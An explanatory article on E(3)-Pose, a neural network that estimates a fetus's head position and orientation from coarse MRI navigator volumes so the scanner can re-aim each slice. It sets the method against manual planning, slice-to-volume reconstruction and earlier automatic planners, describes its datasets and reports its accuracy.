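# E(3)-Pose: an AI model that tracks the fetal head during an MRI scan

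## Fetal brain MRI and the problem of movement

E(3)-Pose is a neural network that estimates where a fetus's head is and which way it faces (together, its "pose") from a coarse three-dimensional MRI scan of the womb. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston Children's Hospital and the French research institute Inria built it so that an MRI scanner can follow a moving fetus. The scanner takes a quick, rough image, the network estimates the head's pose, and the scanner aims its next detailed image to match. Radiologists check the detailed images for signs of abnormal brain development. The "E(3)" in the name is mathematical shorthand for all the shifts, rotations and reflections of three-dimensional space.

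The first author is Ramya Muthukrishnan, a doctoral student at MIT in the group of Polina Golland, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. *3D fetal head pose estimation from MRI navigators with equivariant networks* (Muthukrishnan, Billot and colleagues, 2025), an abstract for the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine, described an early version of the method. The team posted the full paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2025. *Towards real-time navigation in diagnostic fetal brain MRI* (Muthukrishnan, Wighton and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for the same society's meeting in Cape Town on 9–14 May, described running the method on a real scanner. The team posted a corrected and longer version of the full paper in June 2026 and presented the paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), which ran from 8 to 12 September 2026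 in Malmö, Sweden, according to ECVA's *The 19th European Conference on Computer Vision* (2026).

Most people who know of the model will have heard of it from MIT News, which covered it on 19 October 2026. In *Why teaching AI about symmetry could make prenatal diagnosis more reliable*, Ouyang (2026) describes how Muthukrishnan, a computer scientist who began with no background in physics, had to get her software working on hospital hardware. "I was not prepared for how many times I would crash the scanner," Muthukrishnan says. The article is in-house, as Ouyang works for MIT's Jameel Clinic, which helped fund the research. It raises the hope of earlier and more accurate diagnoses and fewer repeat hospital visits, but the model could find the head without delivering any of these benefits.

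### Why a suspicious ultrasound leads to an MRI

Ultrasound is the routine check on a fetus's brain. *European recommendations on practices in pediatric neuroradiology* (2022) recommends it as the first screening method, but advises doctors to consider an MRI as well when the position of the fetus, the mother's build, too little amniotic fluid or a narrow field of view limits the ultrasound. Doctors also use MRI to confirm ultrasound findings such as enlarged fluid spaces in the brain (ventriculomegaly), a malformation, a tumour or a bleed. MRI shows soft tissue with more contrast and finer detail than ultrasound.

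The best numbers on what MRI adds to ultrasound come from MERIDIAN, a study at 16 fetal medicine centres in the United Kingdom. *Use of MRI in the diagnosis of fetal brain abnormalities in utero* (Griffiths, Bradburn and Campbell, 2017) reports the results. Between July 2011 and August 2014, researchers recruited women whose ultrasound at 18 weeks of pregnancy or later had suggested a fetal brain abnormality. Each woman had an MRI within 14 days, and the researchers later checked both diagnoses against imaging after birth or a post-mortem examination. Across 570 fetuses, ultrasound gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases and MRI in 93%, a net gain of about 140 correct diagnoses. The MRI led doctors to manage the pregnancy differently in more than a third of cases.

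Two years later the group published the full results in *MRI in the diagnosis of fetal developmental brain abnormalities* (Griffiths, Bradburn and colleagues, 2019). MRI raised the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 92% at 18 to 23 weeks of pregnancy, and by more after that, from 65% to 94%. The extra cost was less than £600 per patient. But much of the data was reported by the referring doctors, which could have biased the results. Neither ultrasound nor MRI reliably identified the children who had delayed development at age two or three, although MRI was better at ruling such problems out.

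Every woman in MERIDIAN already had a suspicious ultrasound, so the study cannot measure how many abnormalities ultrasound misses. Radiologists reached the 93% diagnostic accuracy with technologists aiming the scanner by hand and repeating scans as needed. In a similar group of patients, the better aim E(3)-Pose is meant to provide could therefore add at most seven percentage points, and some of the remaining errors surely have other causes. There may be more to gain from shortening sessions and from getting usable images in sessions that would otherwise fail.

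### Slices and stacks

MRI scanners build images out of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Each voxel is a small block of space with one brightness value. For an adult brain, a scanner can spend minutes measuring the whole volume at once, in voxels with equal sides, and software can then slice the result at any angle. But each measurement in such a scan carries information about the entire volume, so if the head turns halfway through, this movement degrades the whole image. Because a fetus cannot lie still on request, detailed 3D scans of its brain are not feasible in ordinary practice.

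Radiologists therefore work with two-dimensional images, or slices. The usual technique is called HASTE (half-Fourier acquisition single-shot turbo spin-echo) on Siemens machines. The scanner sends in one radio pulse to excite a thin slab of tissue and then reads out the whole slice. This takes less than a second according to *In vivo T2 measurements of the fetal brain*, which is fast enough to freeze most movement. *Fetal Brain Motion Estimation to Evaluate Motion-induced Artifacts in HASTE MRI* gives a time of 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, plus a delay of more than a second before the next slice because safety rules limit how much radio energy the body may absorb. The E(3)-Pose team's slices are 3 mm thick, with pixels of 1.25 by 1.25 mm, and the scanner takes one every 2.5 seconds.

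*Retrospective motion correction in foetal MRI for clinical applications* (Uus, Egloff Collado and colleagues, 2022) explains the trade-off in choosing slice thickness. Slices of 4 to 5 mm give a faster scan and a cleaner signal but can miss small structures. Slices of 3 mm or less show more but take longer, which gives the fetus more time to move.

A stack is a series of parallel slices that together cover the brain. Radiologists want three stacks. The sagittal stack runs from left to right, so each slice shows the head in profile. The coronal stack runs from back to front, and the axial stack from bottom to top. These directions are relative to the fetus's head, whatever its angle inside the mother. This makes slice prescription, the step of setting each slice's position and angle, difficult. Uus and colleagues describe a routine in which the technologist plans the first stack from rough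 overview images of the whole uterus, then plans each later stack afresh because the fetus has usually moved. The protocol in *Fetal brain volumes and brain gyrification index associated with opioid exposure*, a 2026 study at two American universities, is typical. Each stack had 46 slices of 3 mm and took 52 seconds. The scan was done once for each direction and repeated whenever movement had spoiled the result.

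### What movement does to a stack

Even when each slice in a stack is sharp, the head can move between slices, leaving them "all over the place," as Muthukrishnan says in Ouyang's article. In a brain 80 mm long, the tissue at either end is 40 mm from the centre. If the head turns 10 degrees about that centre between one slice and the next, this tissue moves about 7 mm, which is more than the thickness of two slices. If the turn tips the head relative to the planned slices, the next slice crosses the previous one at one end of the brain and misses a wedge of tissue at the other.

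The slice is now oblique, or tilted away from the anatomical direction that the radiologist asked for. This matters, for example, when checking the corpus callosum, the broad band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In some fetuses this band never forms (agenesis of the corpus callosum). To detect this, a radiologist needs a sagittal slice straight down the midline, where the band appears in profile. A slice tilted by 10 degrees is 3.5 mm off the midline at a distance of 20 mm from where the two cross, which is more than the slice's thickness. It can then be hard to tell whether the corpus callosum is absent or the slice missed it.

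The unseen wedge is a coverage gap, measured as the share of the brain's volume that no slice in the stack captured. Even a small gap can matter. The cerebellum, the structure at the back of the head that helps to coordinate movement, makes up only 3 to 6% of the brain's volume in the second and third trimesters. A 3% gap is therefore as large as the entire cerebellum in some fetuses. Real gaps tend to be wedges and slivers spread through the brain, so a stack would rarely miss the whole cerebellum, but a wedge in the wrong place could hide a good part of it.

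Software cannot straighten the slices of a single stack after the scan. Hoffmann, Abaci Turk and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid head‐pose detection for automated slice prescription of fetal‐brain MRI*, give two reasons. The slices are at least three times as thick as their pixels are wide, so an image cut across them is blocky in one direction, and neighbouring slices no longer fit together after movement. Some methods combine many stacks into one corrected volume, and others correct for movement during the scan, but hospitals usually take the stack again.

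### How often stacks fail

Technologists call the resulting routine "chasing the fetus", and Hoffmann and colleagues tried to measure it. They drew stacks at random from Boston Children's Hospital's archive of scans made between July 2013 and March 2018, and judged whether the slices matched any of the three standard directions. Of the 106 stacks they could label, 25.5% clearly matched none of them. Another 21 were too damaged, or cut off too early, to label. If those also count as failures, 48 of the 127 stacks, or about 38%, had little or no diagnostic value.

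The sample is small, with 13 sessions from 10 mothers at one hospital. The ratings seem fairly reliable, as a second rater, working blind, found 24.3% of stacks wrongly oriented, and the two raters agreed on about nine in ten of the stacks that both had labelled. A radiologist would presumably have rejected more stacks, because the raters accepted any that began at the right angle, even if they went wrong later. The raters did this to isolate cases where the fetus had moved between the planning of a stack and its start.

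Hoffmann and colleagues also looked at timing in 2,722 stacks from a larger set of sessions (473 by one count in their paper, 450 by another). A stack typically took 54 seconds, and stacks typically started 67 seconds apart, so a technologist who aims a stack using the previous one is relying on information about a minute old. Sessions averaged roughly six stacks, although three good ones would be enough. Some of the extra stacks may have been planned from the beginning, so this is not a clean measure of repeats, but it is consistent with each direction taking about two attempts.

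In 2020, Xiao and colleagues simulated the effect of fetal movement on a stack of slices. They extracted real brain movements from 24 series of coarse 3D scans, taken every 2 to 4 seconds for 10 to 30 minutes, of fetuses between 25 and 35 weeks. They then calculated what a stack would have captured if the scanner had kept to its original plan while the head moved. They called a stack good if it missed less than 15% of the brain and if less than 15% fell under overlapping slices. About a third of the simulated stacks did not meet these criteria. They consider this an underestimate, since it leaves out blurring within a slice and does not count tilt itself against a stack.

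The figures of a quarter, a third and 38% measure somewhat different things, and none comes from a large sample of hospitals, but all three show that failure is routine. It is less clear which patients are most affected. Uus and colleagues report more movement in younger fetuses, which have more fluid around them and more room to turn. Hoffmann and colleagues found no link between age and wrong orientation in their archive, but with only 13 sessions they were unlikely to detect one unless it was very strong.

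All this takes time. At Boston Children's Hospital and many others, a radiologist also attends the scan to judge right away whether each stack is good enough.

### Navigator volumes

The technologist works from a minute-old picture, so the E(3)-Pose team's scanner gets a fresher one by taking a navigator volume before each slice. A navigator is a fast, coarse 3D image of a region about 32 cm by 32 cm by 12 cm, used only to locate the head. According to the team's project page, *Self-driving Fetal Brain MRI*, the scanner then shifts and turns the next slice to match the head, and centres the next navigator on the head so that the fetus does not drift out of view. The computer has to finish its estimate in the roughly one second between a navigator and its slice.

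The speed of a navigator scan limits its detail. Navigator voxels measure 4 to 6 mm on each side, so each contains 14 to 46 times as much tissue as a voxel in a diagnostic slice. The eyes are the most useful landmarks for telling the front of the head from the back. Hoffmann and colleagues use a figure of about 14 mm for the width of a fetal eye at 31 weeks, which is two to four voxels across in a navigator.

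The scanning process itself causes a second difficulty. An MRI signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, which the scanner's magnet lines up. A radio pulse tips the nuclei over, and they give off the signal as they swing. They then need up to a few seconds to line up again. The pulse for a diagnostic slice tips them by a full 90 degrees, so the tissue in that slice can give little signal just afterwards. The navigator is acquired before the tissue has recovered, so it shows a dark band where the previous slice was. This is called a spin history artifact, after spin, the property of the nuclei that makes MRI possible.

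The band runs through the brain because the previous slice was aimed there, and better aim makes this more certain. In the worst navigators, the band covers both eyes, the voxels are at their largest and the brain is nearly spherical, so even a person would struggle to tell which way the fetus is facing. The navigator hardly disturbs the slices, since each of its pulses tips the nuclei by only 5 degrees.

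### Convolutional networks in brief

The software that turns a navigator into a head pose is a convolutional neural network, or CNN, the standard tool for analysing images by computer since the early 2010s. At bottom a CNN is a long series of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers, the weights. Its basic operation uses a small block of weights known as a kernel. In E(3)-Pose the kernels that work on orientation measure 5 by 5 by 5 voxels. The computer lays the kernel over one spot in the image, multiplies each of the 125 brightness values there by the weight that lies on top of it, and adds up the products. The sum becomes one voxel of a new image. Then the kernel moves on by a voxel and the computer does the same again, until it has covered the whole volume. In symbols:

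output(x) = Σ w(u) · input(x + u)

where x is the spot in the image, u runs over the 125 cells of the kernel, and w(u) is the weight in each cell. A kernel with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other produces large values wherever bright tissue borders on dark, for instance where the fluid around the brain meets the skull.

One such step detects little more than edges. A CNN applies many kernels side by side and feeds their outputs to further layers of kernels. Between layers it applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without this rule, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single convolution. The CNN also shrinks the images between layers, so that a kernel in a late layer covers a large part of the head. The last layer's output may be a label for every voxel (brain or not brain) or a few numbers that describe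 a direction. E(3)-Pose contains one network of each kind.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and the researchers assemble scans for which people have already marked the right answer. The computer runs a scan through the network and calculates a single number, the loss L, that measures how far the output is from the truth. Calculus gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and the computer nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it:

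w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After many thousands of rounds the errors on the training scans become small. What counts is the error on scans that played no part in training, and here CNNs have a well-known weakness: they can do very well on images like the ones they trained on and badly on images that differ. For fetal heads the difference is large. Plenty of clean research scans exist for training, while navigators are coarse, noisy and striped with dark bands.

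Because a CNN slides the same kernel across the whole image, shifting the head by a few voxels produces the same values in a new place, so the network does not need separate training examples for every position. Rotating the head, however, rearranges the brightness values under the kernel and changes the sums. An ordinary CNN therefore has to learn each orientation from examples, and a fetus's head, unlike that of a patient on a scanner table, can be at any angle.

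## Correcting for movement during the scan or after it

Head movement between slices can be corrected during the scan or after it. In prospective correction, a computer tracks the head while the scan is running and re-aims the scanner to follow it. E(3)-Pose is a tool for this kind of correction. In retrospective correction, the scanner takes its slices as planned, and software later works out where each one cut through the head and combines them into a consistent 3D volume. For fetal brains, retrospective correction is older and better established, and it is now good enough that re-aiming the scanner needs some justification.

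### Building a volume after the scan

The standard retrospective method is slice-to-volume reconstruction, which researchers have applied to fetal brains since about 2006. It starts from several stacks of slices, usually taken in different directions. A slice 3 mm thick shows fine detail within its plane but blurs detail across its thickness, so a sagittal and an axial stack each supply detail that the other lacks. Because the head moves between slices, the software can't simply overlay the stacks. It has to estimate the pose of every slice together with the volume.

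The software does this in rounds. It starts with a guess at each slice's pose, typically based on where the scanner was pointing, and merges the slices into a rough, blurry volume. Then it shifts and rotates each slice within that volume until the slice matches the tissue there as closely as possible. It merges the slices again using these better poses, which gives a sharper volume to match them against, and repeats the cycle until the poses stop changing much. It gives little or no weight to slices that don't match the volume anywhere, for example because the head moved while the scanner was taking them.

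In mathematical terms, the software looks for the volume x and the poses T₁, T₂, … that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₖ ‖yₖ − A(Tₖ) x‖² + λ R(x)

Here yₖ is the kth measured slice. A(Tₖ) simulates the scanner by cutting the volume at pose Tₖ and blurring the cut over the slice's thickness. The first part of the sum therefore measures how far the simulated slices are from the measured ones. R(x) penalizes implausibly rough volumes, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

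This process depends on a good first guess. If the fetus turned a long way, the first merged volume is blurred, the software aligns the slices to that blurred volume, and later rounds may never correct the error. SVoRT (2022) addresses this with a transformer, a type of neural network that compares every item in a sequence with every other. The transformer takes the slices from all the stacks, predicts all their poses at once, then refines them using the volume they produce. NeSVoR (2023) stores the volume as a small neural network instead of a grid of voxels. This network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the brightness there. The software adjusts the network and the slice poses together until the simulated slices match the real ones, and can then produce the volume at any voxel size. Four people, including Golland, co-wrote both the NeSVoR and E(3)-Pose papers, so the same laboratories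 are working on correction both during and after the scan.

In newer work, Dannecker, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning Slice-to-Volume Reconstruction in Fetal Brain MRI using Implicit Neural Representations*, store the volume in a network as NeSVoR does, but train it beforehand on other reconstructions so that each new one has a better starting point. *SUFFICIENT* (2025) instead fits its network to a single patient's scan. *Fast and Explicit* (2025) builds the volume out of soft 3D blobs, for which the blurring across a thick slice has an exact formula. *PRIME-SVR* (2026) extends reconstruction to maps of T2, a tissue property that describes how long the MRI signal takes to fade. *cSVR* (2026) uses convolutional networks, as did a 2024 method by Young, Balbastre and colleagues. The 2024 method works from a single stack, although Hoffmann and colleagues had considered it impractical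 in 2021 to correct movement in a single stack after the scan.

Reconstruction also needs fewer stacks than it used to. Hoffmann and colleagues put the minimum at nine, but *Automated Fetal Brain MRI Biometry in Healthy and Pathological Cases* (2026) used NeSVoR to build volumes with 0.5 mm voxels from examinations with three or more stacks of 3 mm slices. However, the study's 122 scans were selected to cover the whole brain and be free of excessive movement, so they came from the patients for whom movement correction matters least.

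### What reconstruction cannot do

If no slice in any stack passed through a particular piece of tissue, changing the volume there changes none of the simulated slices. The first part of the sum therefore stays the same whatever the software puts in the hole, and only the penalty R(x) determines what goes there. The result is usually a smooth blend of the surroundings, though a trained network may instead fill the hole with something that resembles the brains in its training data. Either result can look normal even though the scanner never measured that tissue.

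Taking several stacks reduces this problem. If three stacks each missed a random 10% of the brain, only about 0.1% would be missing from all three. But tissue captured by only one stack will still be blurred in one direction, and a fetus that moves enough to ruin one stack is likely to ruin the next one too.

In a hospital, timing is probably the bigger problem. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody could judge a reconstruction until the scanner had taken all the stacks and the computer had worked for about ten minutes. Alena Uus and colleagues have since connected the reconstruction software to a scanner, a setup most hospitals do not have. In *Scanner-based real-time three-dimensional brain + body slice-to-volume reconstruction* (2025), they report that in 12 fetuses at 22 to 40 weeks, the volume was ready on average 6 minutes and 42 seconds after the last stack, while the woman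 was still being examined. This is soon enough to take another stack if the volume is poor, but too late to correct a stack while it is being taken.

### From adult heads to fetal heads

Prospective correction is routine in some scans of adult brains. PROMO, which White and colleagues introduced in 2010, takes small navigator images during a longer scan, tracks the head from one image to the next, and moves the scanner's frame of reference to follow it. In 2011 Hess and colleagues used volumetric navigators, coarse 3D images like those in E(3)-Pose, to correct for movement during a scan that measures the chemistry of one small block of brain.

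This is fairly easy in adults. The head rests in a known position and usually moves by a few millimetres or degrees, so the software can align each navigator with the first one. A fetus can turn over completely, and its head is surrounded by fluid and the mother's organs, which appear in the image but do not move with the head. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, these surroundings make it difficult to align the fetal brain automatically to a reference brain, which is the usual way to aim an adult scan.

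In 2016, Borjan Gagoski, who later co-authored the E(3)-Pose paper, and colleagues took a volumetric navigator between HASTE slices to detect fetal head movement as it happened. *Real-time fetal brain tracking for functional fetal MRI* (Neves Silva, Aviles Verdera and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an extension of an earlier technique that aligned each navigator with the one before. This alignment gives the change since the previous navigator but not the direction in which the fetus is facing, so somebody still has to aim the first slice correctly, and small errors can add up over a stack of 30 slices. To aim a slice from a single navigator, the computer needs to recognise the anatomy.

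Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fetal Pose Estimation in Volumetric MRI Using a 3D Convolution Neural Network*, trained a network to find landmarks on the fetus in series of coarse MRI volumes lasting 10 to 30 minutes. Its average error was 4.47 mm, and 96.4% of its estimates were within 10 mm. Their immediate purpose was to study how fetuses move, but they hoped the work would later lead to better-aimed scans.

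### Planning a whole stack from one pose

The simplest way to use a head pose is to estimate it once, just before a stack, and use it to aim all the slices. Hoffmann and colleagues designed their 2021 method for this. The scanner takes a scout, a coarse image of the whole uterus, in about 5 seconds. The brain, the eyes and the fluid around the brain are brighter than their surroundings, so the software looks for bright blobs whose outlines hardly change as it varies the brightness threshold. The user has to supply the fetus's age, and the software discards blobs of the wrong size or shape for that age. It then picks out the brain and the pair of blobs most likely to be the eyes.

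The line through the eyes gives the left-right direction, and the line from the centre of the brain to the midpoint between the eyes roughly gives the forward direction. But the two eyes look alike, and if the software swaps them, the estimated head is upside down. Hoffmann and colleagues resolved this by splitting the brain along its longest axis and taking the half on the same side as the eyes as the lower half.

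In a test on 41 scouts from 18 healthy third-trimester fetuses, the method found the brain and told the eyes apart in 95.1% of scouts. Its average rotation error in those successes was 5.1 degrees, and it took 2.3 seconds. It did nearly as well in a few third-trimester fetuses with enlarged fluid spaces. At 14 to 21 weeks it succeeded only 18.2% of the time, mostly because it could not find the brain. This is a serious limitation because many women are referred for an MRI at around 20 weeks.

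The paper contrasts the 95% with the 74.5% of stacks that technologists had aimed correctly at Boston Children's Hospital, but this comparison favors the software because the technologists' failures include cases where the fetus moved after they had planned the stack. The software only had to find the head in an existing image, on a separate computer, and no scanner acted on the result. It also did much worse when the E(3)-Pose team tested an updated version on navigators. The method does, however, provide a pose that is perhaps 10 seconds old instead of a minute old.

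Neves Silva, McElroy and colleagues (2024), in *Fully automated planning for anatomical fetal brain MRI on 0.55T*, aimed real scans automatically. They used a scanner at St Thomas' Hospital in London with a 0.55 tesla magnet, compared with 1.5 or 3 tesla in most hospital scanners. Such machines are cheaper and have a wider opening, but their signal is weaker, so the slices usually have to be thicker and good aim matters more. The scout scan took less than 30 seconds and was already part of the hospital's protocol. One network found the brain in it, and a second found the eyes and the lower edge of the cerebellum. The computer used these points to calculate the three standard slice directions and sent them to the scanner.

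The study covered nine fetuses between 20 and 37 weeks. For each fetus, the computer planned three stacks and a radiographer planned three, giving 27 of each kind. Planning took the computer under 5 seconds, compared with an average of 1.5 minutes for a specialist and 4 minutes for a novice. A radiographer who did not know how each stack had been planned judged that 22 of the automatic stacks and 24 of the manual ones did not need repeating. With so few stacks, that difference could easily be chance. The others needed repeating because of severe tilt, but every stack covered the whole brain.

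Automatic planning was about as good as manual planning and much faster, but neither worked very well. A radiologist tried to make up to five standard measurements on each stack, and managed an average of 2.14 with automatic planning and 2.07 with manual planning. About a third of the stacks in each group had no immediate clinical value. The radiologist could measure the corpus callosum in one of the nine fetuses with manual planning and in none with automatic planning. The thick slices (4.5 mm) and weak magnet may explain some of these results. Some of the tilt may be due to outdated information about the head's position. Each stack took 55 seconds, so if the three ran back to back, the last one began nearly two minutes after the scout.

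Planning from landmarks has since spread to other organs. *Automatic flow planning for fetal cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging*, published in 2025, describes a similar system for measuring blood flow in the large vessels near the fetal heart. The system ran in six of seven fetuses and took about 18 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 minutes for specialists.

### Following the head during the scan

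A plan based on the first pose becomes less reliable from the first slice onward, however accurate that pose was. This is the main criticism of earlier automatic planning in *Equivariant Symmetry-Aware Head Pose Estimation for Fetal MRI* (Muthukrishnan, Gagoski and colleagues, 2025). With a navigator before every slice, the pose is only about one second old. If the head turns 10 degrees halfway through a stack, a system that planned once will take the second half at the wrong angle, while one that re-aims every slice should take at most one slice at the wrong angle.

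Two other fetal systems adjust a scan while it is running, but neither does this. The system that Neves Silva, Aviles Verdera and colleagues tested in 2023 follows the head during functional MRI, in which the scanner images the same region repeatedly to track oxygen levels. Each image also serves as the navigator for later ones, so tracking adds no scan time. It worked live in ten fetuses, some under 18 weeks. But the scanner could only shift its field of view, not turn it, and each correction arrived two repetitions (23 seconds) late. That is soon enough to keep the brain in the picture but would be too late for aiming slices 3 mm thick.

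*Real-Time Targeted Slice Reacquisition for Motion-Corrupted Fetal Diffusion MRI* (Aviles Verdera, Neves Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the second and most recent system, which retakes bad slices instead of adjusting the scanner's aim. Diffusion MRI maps how freely water moves through tissue. It needs many images of the same brain, and movement can black out individual slices. The software finds the brain in every slice, flags slices at least 35% darker than the brain as a whole, and has the scanner repeat them with the right settings. If six or more slices in a volume are bad, the scanner repeats the whole volume.

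They tried the software on 14 fetuses at two hospitals and completed the full procedure in 12. Retaking slices took about half as long as the conventional approach, which is to repeat everything and discard the bad images later. However, the scanner takes the replacement slices at the old position, on the assumption that the head has barely moved. Aviles Verdera and colleagues propose adding automatic planning to fix this. A system that detects ruined slices would complement one that tracks the head, since even a correctly positioned slice is ruined if the fetus kicks while the scanner is reading it out.

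### The price of re-aiming every slice

Acquiring a navigator before every slice takes time. The E(3)-Pose team has not published how much time this adds, but the total time per stack can be roughly estimated. The team's protocol allows 2.5 seconds per slice, and slices took 3 to 3.5 seconds in the scans with navigators that it has already collected. At those rates, a stack of 30 slices would take 75 to 105 seconds, or 87 to 117 seconds including the usual pause of about 12 seconds between stacks.

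Conventional stacks in Hoffmann and colleagues' archive started 67 seconds apart. If 25% to 38% of them fail, each usable stack takes about 90 to 108 seconds. On these numbers, re-aiming would take roughly as long as conventional scanning if it never failed. It would save time with the more restless fetuses, who need many repeats, and add time with those who keep still. The estimate is crude, because the two sets of scans differ in slice count and settings. Some of the navigator's time may also fit into the pauses between slices that safety limits on radio energy already require.

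The navigators are also worse images than scouts. A scout comes before any diagnostic slice, so it has no dark band, and the scanner can take several seconds to acquire it and use finer voxels, of 2 to 4 mm. Hoffmann and colleagues and the London group both rely on the eyes, which are the feature most likely to be lost in a navigator.

The two planning methods, which take 2.3 seconds and about 5 seconds, are also too slow in their original form to finish between a navigator and its slice. A technologist can check a proposed plan for a whole stack and reject it, but doesn't have time to check 30 poses in a row with one second for each. Occasional large errors are therefore more dangerous than they are in planning, because a single wrong pose can put a slice through the brain at a useless angle, even if the fetus was still and an ordinary stack would have been fine.

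### Using both

A misaimed slice is still a real image of some part of the brain, and slice-to-volume reconstruction can work out where it belongs. It can also correct the smaller errors that remain when the pose is a few degrees off or the head moves in the second between navigator and slice. Reconstruction cannot recover tissue that no slice covered, but re-aiming during the scan can provide slices through all of the tissue. The poses from the navigators could also serve as the initial guess for reconstruction, making it less likely to settle on a blurred result. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest using pose detection to choose stack directions that complement each other and to cut the number of slices to fit the brain.

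The benefit of combining the two approaches depends on the purpose of the scan. A radiologist who needs a straight midline slice while the patient is still on the table gains most from better-aimed slices. A researcher measuring brain volumes in fetuses that hardly move may need only reconstruction. There is a good case for using both when a restless fetus has a suspected malformation. The E(3)-Pose team has already combined them in one respect, by using slice-to-volume registration, the pose-finding half of reconstruction, to help establish the true head poses against which it tested its network.

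## Head pose: what is estimated, on which scans, and how error is measured

Radiologists plan slices relative to the fetus's head, but the scanner positions them in its own coordinates. The head pose converts between the two. Muthukrishnan and colleagues define axes for the head, with the origin at the brain's centre of mass. The x axis points from left to right, the y axis from back to front, and the z axis from the bottom of the head to the top. A midline sagittal slice is then the plane x = 0, however the fetus is lying.

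A point p in the head's coordinates appears in the scan at

R p + t

where t is the position of the brain's centre and R is a rotation matrix, a 3 by 3 grid of numbers that describes the head's orientation. The three columns of R are the directions in which the head's x, y and z axes point in the scan. E(3)-Pose estimates t and R separately, using a different network for each.

### The four datasets

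The team used four datasets of 3D volumes from echo-planar imaging, one of the fastest ways to read out an MRI signal.

| Dataset | Participants | Gestational age | Voxel size | Real spin history artifacts | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-Fetal | 153 | 18–38 weeks | 3 mm | No | Training and testing |
| dHCP | 245 | 20–38 weeks | 2.2 mm | No | Training and testing |
| Clinical-Young | 60 | 18–23 weeks | 1.76–3.5 mm | No | Testing only |
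| Navigators | 9 | 26–36 weeks | 4–6 mm | Yes | Testing only |

dHCP is a public dataset from the developing Human Connectome Project, and the other three come from Boston Children's Hospital. The team trained one copy of the rotation network on Research-Fetal and another on dHCP, then tested both on the clinical scans. They set aside 25 Research-Fetal participants and 49 dHCP participants for testing. (The Research-Fetal groups for training, tuning and testing add up to 154 people, one more than the stated total.)

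dHCP is the less similar of the two training sets to real navigators. Its images are of higher quality, and they come from a Philips scanner, while the hospital's are from Siemens machines. They also stop just outside the head, covering about 14 by 15 by 11 cm on average, compared with 30 by 30 by 16 cm in Research-Fetal.

Clinical-Young contains routine hospital scans of ten fetuses at each week of pregnancy from 18 to 23. They are used to test whether the method works on small, undeveloped brains, but they have no dark bands because the scanner took no diagnostic slices between the volumes.

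Only the Navigators dataset matches the intended use. It has 1,210 volumes from 47 stacks, with a HASTE slice after each navigator. But it covers only nine heads, all from one scanner, and volumes of the same head taken a few seconds apart are very similar. Its youngest fetus was at 26 weeks, so the study included no younger fetus scanned with real dark bands.

### Finding the position

To find the head's position, a U-Net first marks the voxels that belong to the brain. A U-Net is a CNN that shrinks an image in stages, then enlarges it again to label every voxel. Shortcuts between the two halves preserve fine detail. The computer then averages the coordinates of all the brain voxels:

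t = Σ x ψ(x) / Σ ψ(x)

Here x runs over the voxels, and ψ(x) is 1 for voxels marked as brain and 0 for the rest.

During training, the team blurred three-quarters of the volumes to voxel sizes of 3 to 8 mm and added artificial dark bands. They placed more of the bands near the edge of the brain, where it becomes hard to tell brain from surrounding tissue. The team also trained the U-Net to mark the eyes, hoping this would make it more reliable, but E(3)-Pose uses only the brain mask.

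The U-Net was trained only on Research-Fetal, because a network trained on the tightly cropped dHCP volumes fails when the image includes the rest of the uterus. So even the version of E(3)-Pose "trained on dHCP" finds the head with a U-Net trained on Research-Fetal.

The team scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two masks share divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. The position error is the distance between the estimated and true centres. The table gives averages and the standard deviation of the position error.

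| Dataset | Dice coefficient | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Research-Fetal | 0.96 | 0.9 ± 0.8 mm |
| dHCP | 0.98 | 0.8 ± 0.8 mm |
| Clinical-Young | 0.94 | 0.9 ± 1.1 mm |
| Navigators | 0.89 | 3.8 ± 2.8 mm |

A mediocre mask can still give a good position if its errors on opposite sides of the brain cancel out. Suppose the brain is a sphere 80 mm across. A mask that is slightly too small all the way round could have a Dice coefficient of 0.89 and its centre in the right place. If the missing part is all at one end, the centre is off by about 6 mm for the same Dice coefficient. A dark band near the edge of the brain could easily cause this lopsided error.

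An average error of 3.8 mm is less than the width of most navigator voxels but more than the thickness of a diagnostic slice. Only the part of the error perpendicular to the slice changes which tissue the scanner captures, and that part averages about 1.9 mm if errors are equally likely in every direction. A perpendicular error that is the same for every slice only shifts the whole stack, but one that varies leaves gaps between some slices and makes others overlap. The error also differs widely between fetuses, from 2.0 mm in the best case to 7.4 mm in the worst.

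The computer also uses the mask to crop the volume for the rotation network. It leaves a 40% margin around the brain, so a flawed mask rarely cuts off useful anatomy. The team found that mask errors had little effect on the rotation estimates.

### Describing a rotation with numbers

Three numbers describe the head's position, and they change only slightly when the head moves slightly. Orientation also needs at least three numbers, but no set of three can describe every orientation smoothly, as *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

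One common way to describe an orientation is the axis-angle vector. Any orientation can be reached from a reference orientation by a single turn about some axis, so an arrow can represent it, with its direction giving the axis and its length the angle. Near half a turn, a small movement of the head can reverse the arrow. A turn of 179 degrees about an upward axis is a long arrow pointing up. If the head turns two degrees further, to 181 degrees, the shortest way to reach that orientation from the reference is to turn 179 degrees the other way, so the arrow points down.

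Quaternions, which use four numbers, have a similar problem. For a turn by an angle α about an axis a (an arrow of length 1), the quaternion is

q = (cos(α/2), sin(α/2) a)

Adding a full turn to α leaves the orientation unchanged but reverses the sign of all four numbers, so q and −q describe the same orientation. *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (Geist, Frey and colleagues, 2024) calls this property double cover. A rule for choosing between the two, such as keeping the first number positive, brings back the jump at half a turn.

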